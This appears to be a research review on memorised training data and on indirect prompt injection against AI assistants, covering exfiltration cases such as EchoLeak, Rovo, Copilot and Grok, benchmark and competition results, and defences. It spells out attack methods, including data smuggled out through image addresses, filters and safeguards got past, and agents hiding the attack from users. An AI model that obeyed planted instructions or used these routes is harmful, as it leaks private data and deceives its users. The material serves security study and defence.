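The settings differed between models and each figure comes from the most successful run, so the table does not rank the models by safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, yet most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had been trained, and every model failed at the first step. The results apply only to the versions tested, which newer models have since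 surpassed.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Some companies let customers pay to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of other books. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the paper's main measure, and the longest unbroken copied passage was over 460 words.

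In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the finding of long copies but rejects the 85–90% figure. Cooper, who also worked on the two book studies above, objects that the measure counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. The summaries also gave the models names, events and some of the original wording. A fair check would run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues compared their results with matches between unrelated books, but this does not show how much a summary of the same book increases the matches.

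The paper's own breakdown supports the objection to the short matches. When models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as memorised were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. Results varied widely between books, and long matches covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output. The evidence for extensive recall of a few books is therefore much stronger than the evidence for near-complete recall in general.

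### Does the language matter?

In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned small text generators on translated medical sentences in four languages, then prompted them with fragments of that training text. Five-word prompts extracted fewer than 1,000 different pieces of text in English, about 1,200 in French, over 6,000 in Spanish and over 8,000 in Italian.

They attribute the gap to features of the languages, such as how repetitive they are. But each language had a different base model, and the English one was a compressed version of GPT-2, so differences between the models may explain some or all of the gap. The ranking of the languages also changed in a second test, which used different models and had an attacker guess whether a given text had been in the training data. English was the most exposed in that test, with 59% of guesses correct, while French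 was at 50%, no better than chance. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes another multilingual study, which found that among similar languages, those with less training data tend to be memorised more.

### Defences and their costs

Since repetition increases recall, developers can **remove duplicates** before training. The main drawback is the computing needed to find repeated passages in hundreds of gigabytes of text. Removing duplicate documents is not enough, because a secret can occur many times within one document, as the random string in GPT-2's data did. Models also memorise some passages that occur only a few times. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of a model called Pythia, each trained with and without duplicates. Removing duplicates did not reduce the number of different memorised sequences they extracted from the larger one, which was 1.31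 million without duplicates in the training data and 1.28 million with them.

**Differentially private training** limits how much any single training record can influence the finished model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, *M* the training procedure, which involves chance, and *S* any set of models it might produce. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

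Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, adding one person's record to the training data raises the probability of any result, including a model that recites the record, by at most 11%. This guarantee holds whatever prompts an attacker tries. Developers usually provide it by capping each record's effect on a training step and adding random noise. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2020 that this method lengthens training and makes models less accurate, especially on rare material.

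The guarantee also weakens when the same secret occurs in several records. With 30 copies, the factor e^0.1 becomes e^3, or about 20. On web data, it is hard to decide what counts as one record, because a person's phone number may appear on many pages.

**Output filters** block replies that match protected text, without changing the model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter returned an empty reply when it detected recitation, but Ahmed and colleagues got past it by adjusting their settings and requests. To compare replies with protected text, the provider has to store that text or an index of it. Filters can miss approximate copies, and a filter on a company's server doesn't check replies from a model that people download and run themselves.

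**Unlearning** tries to remove the influence of chosen data after training. The most direct way is to retrain the model without the data, but this requires repeating the training. Other methods need less computation because they adjust the existing weights, but they may damage the model's other abilities, and it is hard to show that the data's influence is gone. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2026, still lists verifiable forgetting as a direction for future research.

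A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text, as Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 405B show. Before chat training, the model scored as high as 92% on their coverage measure. Chat training lowered the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on another author's novels raised them again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The measure is too loose to show how much of each book the model had memorised, but the second rise suggests that chat training had hidden much of the text without removing it. An unlearning method could fail in the same way, so a convincing test would have to include further training as well as new prompts.

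## How does injected text get private data out of an application?

An application connected to a mailbox can leak a message that arrived this morning, whereas a model can recite training text only if it has memorised it. An attacker without access to the mailbox can cause such a leak by planting text that the assistant will read, as in the indirect injections that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, provided the data has a route out of the application.

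In an invented example, Nora prepares bids for a building firm. Her email assistant can search her mailbox and files, and it shows its replies in a browser window that displays pictures. A competitor wants to know what the firm will bid for a new school.

1. The competitor sends Nora an email that looks like a supplier's delivery terms. One paragraph tells the reader to look up the school bid and to add a picture whose web address contains the price. The email crosses the boundary between the outside world and the company, which mail systems leave open on purpose.
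2. Two days later, Nora asks the assistant about delivery terms. It finds this email along with two real ones and puts all three into the model's context. This crosses the boundary between untrusted and trusted content.
3. The model takes the planted paragraph as a request from Nora, which crosses the boundary between data and instructions.
4. The assistant searches Nora's files and finds the price, £412,000. It works with Nora's permissions, so the file store allows the search. This crosses the boundary between what the competitor may read and what Nora may read.
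5. The model's reply includes a picture from the competitor's website, at an address ending in 412000. Nora's browser requests the picture, and the competitor reads the price in the website's log. The data has now crossed the boundary between the company and the outside world.

Nora sees the delivery terms and perhaps a broken picture. The model's only error was misidentifying the source of an instruction. Mail delivery, search, file access and picture loading all worked as designed.

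### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Nora's assistant has all three, because it can read her files, it reads strangers' emails, and its replies can make her browser contact any website.

Now suppose the assistant shows its replies as plain text, without pictures or links. The competitor's email still arrives, and the model may still follow the instructions in it, but the price appears only on Nora's screen, and she is allowed to see it. This protects the price because the condition of external communication is missing, but it does not stop the injection. The same email could still make the assistant give Nora false delivery terms.

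Removing either of the other conditions would also prevent the theft, but it would make the assistant less useful than blocking external communication would. An assistant without access to private data could not help Nora with her bids. One that read only her colleagues' messages would miss the suppliers' emails, and a colleague might forward the competitor's message anyway. Willison considers external communication the easiest condition to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the channel that let data out. Users can also create all three conditions themselves by connecting tools from different vendors, and then no single vendor can fix the problem.

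The security company Varonis notes in *RovoBlast* (2026) that an assistant does not always need direct internet access to leak data. In SearchLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the assistant could not reach the internet, but data escaped through trusted services and the behaviour of the browser. This fits Willison's third condition, which already covers loading an image or showing the user a link. Nora's assistant cannot open web pages either, but her browser can. A developer therefore has to check every program that handles the model's output, not just the assistant's own tools.

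### Routes out

Most routes depend on the fact that requesting a web page or picture also sends data. The program has to send the address of what it wants, and an address can contain almost any text. The site's owner can read the whole address in a log, even if no such page exists.

**Images** are convenient for attackers because browsers load them without a click. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces this route to attacks on Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to fix it, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and many other products followed. Some applications load images only from approved sites, but attackers can receive data through an approved site too, as in two cases Willison describes. The email program Superhuman approved a Google address where anyone can create a form that stores the data sent to it. Salesforce's Agentforce approved an address whose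 registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. Both companies fixed the flaws.

**Links** work the same way but are less reliable because the victim has to click them. They can still help an attacker when an application blocks images.

**Web requests** can leak data when an assistant opens pages for research or summaries. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an email with hidden instructions made the agent search a Gmail inbox and then visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the victim's computer and network could miss it.

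Anthropic had tried to prevent this kind of theft by blocking Claude's web tool from opening addresses that the model had composed itself. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got round this restriction. The tool could follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out private details by following them, one letter per request. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following such links.

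An assistant that can send **messages** without approval can send private data straight to an attacker. Even messages to the user can leak data. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could send data out in the image request. The data could include links that download files from Microsoft's OneDrive storage without a login, so leaking one short link could expose a whole document.

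**Other tool calls** can publish or upload data. In an attack on a tool that connects agents to the code-sharing site GitHub, text planted in a public bug report led the agent to put private data into a proposed code change. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could upload them to Anthropic's file service. Claude Cowork was allowed to contact that service, and the attacker supplied the key to a different account, so the files went to that account.

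### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email, an attack they called EchoLeak. Microsoft had several safeguards, but the attack got past each of them, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

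| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter removed outside links and images from replies | The filter recognised only some of the ways to write them |
| A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |
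| Copilot named the documents behind its answer | The email said not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

Copilot's search also had to find the email. Aim Labs wrote a long message with sections on many common topics, such as leave and training new staff, and repeated the instructions in each. They expected Copilot's software to split the message into pieces, so that different questions would match different pieces. They did not know exactly how the search worked, but the message came up for questions on various topics.

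After reading the instructions, the model put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. That context could include the chat history and any document Copilot had fetched to answer the user's question. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because text from an outsider directed the model to internal data that the outsider had no right to see. The attack is known as zero-click because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context.

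Aim Labs' attack was a demonstration with no known victims, and researchers had already shown data leaving ChatGPT and other products in 2023. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore overstates the case when it calls the attack the first known use of a prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Ravia claims, more narrowly, that earlier demonstrations either needed the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or could take only limited kinds of data, and that the EchoLeak attack had neither restriction.

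Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

### Rovo, Grok and Copilot in 2026

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, which works across products including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. A user uploads a guide that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo collects tickets and documents, then opens an address on the attacker's site with their contents attached.

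The attack worked even when a company had switched off web search for Rovo, because that setting did not remove the tool that opens web pages. An administrator who had tried to block external communication this way would have wrongly believed the third condition was missing.

Varonis found a different flaw in Rovo. A link to Atlassian's own website could contain a prompt, which Rovo ran in the user's session after one click. Rovo could then search the company's data and use its research agent to send the results to the web. The application itself put the attacker's text where the user's message belongs, so even a model that never confused documents with user messages would have followed it.

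Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the same weakness in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individuals. When a victim clicked a link, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt, searched connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and sent the results out through a web request. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a password. The attack continued even if the victim closed the page immediately. The researchers had asked Copilot why a prompt couldn't run automatically, and found the setting they needed to make it do so in its explanations.

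CoSnitch also included an indirect injection. When Copilot summarised a web page with hidden instructions, it saved the attacker's text in its permanent memory, where it would affect later conversations until the user deleted it. But the data theft in Varonis' tests started with the link, so the tests do not show that reading a web page was enough to cause it.

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an August 2026 attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that began when a user asked it to summarise a web page containing encrypted instructions. The encryption hid the instructions from filters that check text for suspicious commands, but Grok could decrypt them with its own tools. It then sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation to the attacker's site without warning the user. Adversa AI suggests that Grok was more likely to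 follow the instructions because they appeared as the output of code it had just run.

The table compares the vendors' responses to the four reports from 2026.

| Product | Finder | What the victim does | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovo | PromptArmor | Uploads a document and asks for help | Atlassian acknowledged the report of 23 May but had not fixed the flaw more than two months later |
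| Rovo | Varonis | Clicks a link | Atlassian fixed the flaw |
| Copilot Personal | Varonis | Clicks a link | Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and released fixes on 18 August 2026 |
| Grok | Adversa AI | Asks for a summary of a web page | xAI acknowledged the report of 3 June, but the attack still worked on 19 August |

Vendors also disagree about whether such behaviour is a flaw. Willison reports that Google classed one image leak in its programming tool Antigravity as intended behaviour. Researchers showed that a planted support ticket could make Cursor, another programming tool, leak an access token. Cursor's maker replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to trusted content.

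### Use by criminals

The attacks above were all demonstrations by researchers. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools to aim indirect injections at AI agents. Phishing emails normally try to deceive people, but in October the security company Barracuda found some that also carried hidden instructions for AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

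The emails are evidence that criminals have tried the attack, but proving a theft would take evidence that an assistant read an email, followed the planted instruction and sent private data out. In the invented example, the competitor's email would look the same in Nora's mailbox whether or not the attack had worked.

A theft can involve an AI tool without involving prompt injection. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Intruders with an employee's access can give such a tool instructions directly, so its use does not by itself show that planted text deceived a model.

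Summaries of research can blur the distinction further. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the Grok flaw as directly linked to harm and lists passwords among the data taken. Adversa AI had reported a demonstration and did not list passwords among the data taken.

### Attacks that fail or go unseen

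Published reports give a poor idea of how often these attacks fail. Researchers usually publish the version that worked, and many of them work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. One successful demonstration proves that private data can be extracted this way, but it doesn't show how many attempts it took.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a rare case in which the attacks failed. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant called Fiu and try to make it reveal a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against obeying instructions in emails. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some posing as administrators or inventing emergencies, but the secret never leaked. Fiu met all three of Willison's conditions, since it held a secret, read strangers' emails and could reply.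 Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick such a system therefore does not hold for every model. The three conditions make theft possible, but they are not enough to predict how likely it is.

If each of the 6,000 emails had the same independent chance of success, that chance is unlikely to have been above 0.05%. At 0.05%, the probability that all of them would fail is only 0.9995^6000, or about 5%. But the emails varied in quality and were not independent. Early on, Fiu processed them in batches, and obvious attacks made it more likely to treat later emails as attacks, until Irarrázaval gave each email a fresh context. After about 500 emails, Fiu also wrote in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, so attackers had little feedback to help them improve. An email that looks like routine business, as in EchoLeak, might succeed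 more often than this estimate suggests.

Successful attacks may also leave few traces. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user who later reopened the chat saw Rovo's suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the theft. Varonis notes that Copilot's request to the attacker's server looked like the requests it makes for any page it summarizes. If someone who finds a flaw sees no evidence of real attacks, the flaw may not have been used, or its use may have been undetectable.

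Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence, because the company ran the service and could examine its own records, but accounts of the statement differ. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, while *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says only that Microsoft reported no known exploitation, which does not rule out attacks that the company did not detect.

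## How often do current models obey injected instructions?

Researchers measure how often injections succeed by running many of them against agents in simulated applications and counting both successes and failures.

### How an injection test works

A typical test combines a user's task, an attacker's task and planted text. In a test modelled on Nora's email assistant, the user's task would be to find a supplier's delivery terms, the attacker's task would be to send the price of the school bid to an outside address, and the planted text would be the competitor's email. After each run, a program would check whether the price had left the company and, separately, whether Nora had received the right delivery terms.

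AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, is a common example of this design. It gives an agent simulated tools and measures both usefulness and security, as Lee, Wei and colleagues note in *Divide and Inject* (2026). A security score alone could mislead, because an assistant that never opens outside email will avoid any injections there but also fail to find the delivery terms.

It also helps to measure how many of the user's tasks an assistant completes during an attack. Suppose it completes 90 of 100 tasks when nobody interferes and 60 when the emails contain planted text, but carries out the attacker's task only five times. The attack success rate is 5%, but the attacker has also stopped the assistant from finishing a third of the tasks it would otherwise complete.

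### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes and help from AI companies and from British and American government institutes. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and Anthropic's models did best. But contestants saw only made-up names for the models, so they could not favor one company's models by attacking them less hard.

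The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. All the harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work, which makes them harder to recognise than an order to do something unrelated.

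A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then judged whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. Most scenarios used both checks. Two used only the second, and seven used only the first, so a few of the counted successes may have been visible to the user.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes, but the rates differed widely:

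| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more resistant. Models that scored higher on a difficult science exam were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between exam score and attack success was −0.31, too weak in such a small group to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same exam score, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

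All these rates are lower because an attack counted as successful only if the model's reply also hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% in the table. Opus 4.5 hid the attack in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts. For data theft, the relevant rate is how often the model takes the harmful action, because the stolen data is gone even if the user notices straight away.

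Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know much less. But the rates are also averages that include beginners' attempts and rough drafts. Contestants saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and the three-quarters of attempts they didn't submit count as failures. A skilled attacker with the same information could therefore do much better than the average. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the session as a simulation and the planted text as its controls. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

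### Replaying the successful attacks

The organisers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed 45%, and Qwen3 VL, a model with public weights, obeyed 53%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that was not in the competition, obeyed 16%.

Attacks that had fooled Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had fooled Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Practising on a free model may therefore not help an attacker against the most resistant commercial one. An attack that works on the most resistant model will probably work on almost any other, although the evidence for this is only 44 attacks.

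### What repeated attempts add up to

By the formula for repeated independent attempts, an attacker with a 3.2% chance each time would succeed at least once in 50 attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.032)^{50} \approx 80\%$$

The same formula gives 22% for Opus 4.5 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios can never be broken and attempts on the other half succeed 6.4% of the time. The average success rate is still 3.2%, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario has only a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the time no attempt can work.

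The competition shows this effect. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates (the organisers left out four from an opening round). If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, contestants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios may have attracted few attempts, but a more likely reason for most of the gap is that Opus 4.5 was vulnerable in some situations and very hard to fool in others.

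Contestants could improve an attack after seeing why an earlier one failed, and could reuse a good template elsewhere. Success also depended partly on chance. When the organisers sent successful attacks to the same Claude and GPT models a second time, at least half worked again, but many did not. An attacker may therefore gain something by sending a good email twice.

The 80% figure is mainly a reason not to dismiss small percentages. Estimating the danger to a particular application would require measuring repeated attacks on it.

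### How much the wording matters

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim measured how much an attack's success depends on its wording. They gave an agent a made-up secret token, told it never to send the token anywhere except one trusted site, and asked it to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so nothing could leak. An attack counted as successful only if the agent protected the token when given a clean version of the page but tried to leak it when the page contained the planted text.

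GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack in every trial. Rahman and Kim then disguised the same request as a routine technical step, for example by describing the token as a checksum that had to go at the end of the summary. Two of these versions worked every time. Others worked in 70%, 40% or 10% of trials, and some never worked. The results were different for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. One version that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o mini, while another that never worked on GPT-4o succeeded on the smaller model in 85% of trials.

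This effect came mostly from something other than getting round the rule about the token. When the researchers deleted the rule, the success rate of the disguised attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, and the openly worded ones still failed. GPT-4o seems to have followed the disguised requests because they looked like part of the job, while the open ones looked out of place. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where text comes from largely by its style.

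### Where the 96% comes from

Rahman and Kim claim that an attacker who tries three wordings succeeds about 96% of the time. They base this on five versions of the checksum attack, each tested ten times on GPT-4o. The success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. But three independent attempts at 52% would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.48³, or about 89%.

The difference comes from choosing three different wordings out of only five. Success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0% reproduce the published average, the published spread and the published chances of success for one, two, three and four wordings. There are ten ways to pick three of these five wordings. Nine of them include at least one wording that always works. The tenth contains the 60% wording and the two useless ones, and fails 40% of the time. The overall chance of failure is therefore

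$$\frac{1}{10} \times 0.4 = 4\%$$

An attacker may write new wordings instead of choosing from these five. If new wordings had the same mix of success rates, 89% would be the better estimate, but five wordings are too few to estimate the true mix reliably.

The figure also depends on which disguise the attacker starts with. Rahman and Kim wrote five new versions of a second disguise, which presented the token as a configuration setting. The original wording had worked every time, but the new versions averaged a 14% success rate and the best reached 70%, so the other four must have always failed. An attacker who chose three of the five at random would include the good one 60% of the time, for an overall success rate of 42%.

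New disguises were even harder to find. The researchers wrote 13 that used other pretexts, and these failed in all 130 trials. But when they put some of the same pretexts into the page that had already worked, the attack succeeded in 10 of 40 trials. So the 96% applies to someone rewording an attack that already works, not to a newcomer making three attempts.

All six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. The study warns that a benchmark with one fixed wording per attack can show a 0% success rate for a model that would fail against a slightly reworded attack, and this warning probably still applies.

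### Defences against the disguised attacks

Rahman and Kim tested several defences against the same attacks. A broad ban on sending the token out "in any form" reduced GPT-4o's failure rate from 31.9% to zero. When the ban left out those three words and only listed specific forbidden actions, the failure rate was 48.8%. This sensitivity to one phrase suggests that the protection is fragile.

A second model, used only to look for planted instructions, found all 80 disguised attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. But the researchers had told it which kinds of theft to look for, and nobody tried to rewrite the attacks to fool it.

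They also checked outgoing messages for the token. When an attack told GPT-4o to disguise the token, for example by writing it backwards, a simple search often missed it. An improved filter could undo the disguises its makers had anticipated, but it missed the token every time when the attack used a simple letter-substitution cipher they had left out.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for another comparison. SecAlign is a version of this model with extra training to ignore instructions in outside text. In the planner and reader design, one copy of the model chooses actions without seeing the page, and another reads the page without access to the token.

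| Defence | Success rate of disguised attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Page in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |
| Messages allowed only to the trusted site | 0% |

The last two results follow almost directly from the design. A reader without the token can't leak it, and blocking every site outside an approved list stops any message to the attacker. Unlike with the other defences, rewording the attack makes no difference. Both defences have drawbacks. A strict list of sites also blocks legitimate messages. The planner and reader design produced a good summary in nine of ten clean runs, but summarising one page is an easy case because the planner doesn't need to know what the page says.

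The first three rows do not prove that the separate channel or SecAlign made things worse, because each figure comes from one run on a small set of fixed pages. Rahman and Kim say that repeat runs can differ by about 13 percentage points, but their example is 51 successes in one set of 160 trials and 64 in another, a difference of 13 trials, or 8 points. The gap between the first two rows is 17.6 points, larger than either figure, so it may be more than noise. SecAlign blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the unprotected model obeyed it every time. SecAlign's training therefore worked on familiar attacks but did not carry over to these.

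### Results from system cards

AI companies also publish their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave separate results for different settings and numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported these figures:

| Task | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | No | 0% |
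| Using a graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Using a graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Using a graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

Someone could cite Opus 4.6 alone to argue either that prompt injection is solved or that it nearly always works. Opus 4.6 also runs Fiu, the assistant that kept its secret through more than 6,000 emails, although most of those attackers got no feedback.

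The attempts on the graphical interface were also not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attempts would reach a cumulative success rate of 79% after eight tries. The actual attacks took 200, so some test cases must have been far more resistant than others.

Attacks on later models succeeded at low but nonzero rates in coding tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 reported a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would still succeed at least once 56% of the time. The result is much stronger if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark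 from Gray Swan.

The rates for Fable 5 are now two versions old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared in September, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the card for the next version in November.

### Why these figures do not form a ranking

In the competition, 1.1% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 when it operated a computer. The card for Opus 4.6 reports 17.8% for similar work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the newer model was worse. The competition's rate includes rough drafts by hundreds of people, and an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent also hid it. The organisers also switched off Opus 4.5's reasoning mode, while Opus 4.6 was tested with reasoning on.

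The competition's organisers asked companies to turn off their filters so that they could compare the models themselves. Customers care more about the whole product, which can behave very differently. Rahman and Kim tried four planted pages on ChatGPT, including three whose disguises had worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. None of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret, though with so few trials the true leak rate could be as high as about 7%. The product may have used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, so the result does not show which protection worked.

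Attackers who adapt their text to the target are a much harder test for a model than a fixed list of attacks. Lee, Wei and colleagues built a program that split a malicious instruction into incomplete pieces and hid them in a long document, with a cue telling the agent to combine them. After each failure, one language model explained what had gone wrong and another revised the pieces. Across seven models working with email, GitHub and the messaging service Slack, these attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction in one piece. In both cases, the attacker could run the target agent repeatedly before planting the final text, so these figures are closer to a success rate over 200 attempts than to one for a single attempt.

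Fixed lists of attacks also go out of date as developers train newer models to resist them. PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built around long office tasks, is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company sells security services and so has an interest in the claim. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a perfect record on every other known benchmark and still be open to attack.

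## Can a model be trained, or its input filtered, to resist injection?

Developers try to lower these success rates in three main ways. They mark outside text so the model can tell where it begins and ends, train the model to ignore instructions inside it, and run filters that look for attacks in the model's input or output. The competitor's email to Nora is a good test case for all three. It contains delivery terms and a planted request to put the school bid's price in an image's web address.

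### Marking the outside text

Marking needs no training. The application puts delimiters, such as rows of quotation marks, around the email and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. But an attacker who knows the delimiters can type them too. In a completion attack, the planted text appears to end the data, adds a made-up reply to the user's request, and then starts what looks like a new instruction. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) found in *StruQ* that, against an undefended version of Llama 7B, a planted instruction alone worked 6% of the time and a completion attack with the exact delimiters worked 96% of the time.

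An application can make forgery harder by choosing random delimiters for each request or by transforming the text. In spotlighting, a method from 2024, software puts a special symbol between the words of an outside document, or encodes the whole document, and the prompt identifies text in this form as data. The competitor cannot avoid the marking, because the software applies it to the whole document, including the planted paragraph. But a model can still follow instructions in marked text, even when the text is encoded, as Bing Chat did in 2023. Ye and colleagues' probes also suggest that a passage's style affects models more than its label does.

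*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences of this kind on 208 tasks in which the attacker tried to make the reply begin with a fixed word. The table gives the highest success rate among three handwritten attacks.

| Defence in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 75% |
| Delimiters around the data | 50% | 73% |
| Warning not to follow instructions in the data | 35% | 79% |
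| User's task repeated after the data | 55% | 38% |
| One example of an injection being ignored | 0.5% | 45% |

Delimiters alone made almost no difference. The example worked very well on the newer model but not on the older one, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will protect another. Marking could stop the competitor's email if Nora's model already tends to treat marked text only as information. It could also miss the email, because the planted paragraph stays inside the marked area and its request sounds like part of the delivery procedure.

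### Separate channels in StruQ

StruQ applies the remedy for SQL injection to language models. The application sends the instruction and the data separately to a front end, which joins them using reserved tokens. To keep these tokens out of the data, the front end deletes any imitation of them. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forbidden string can join the two halves of another.

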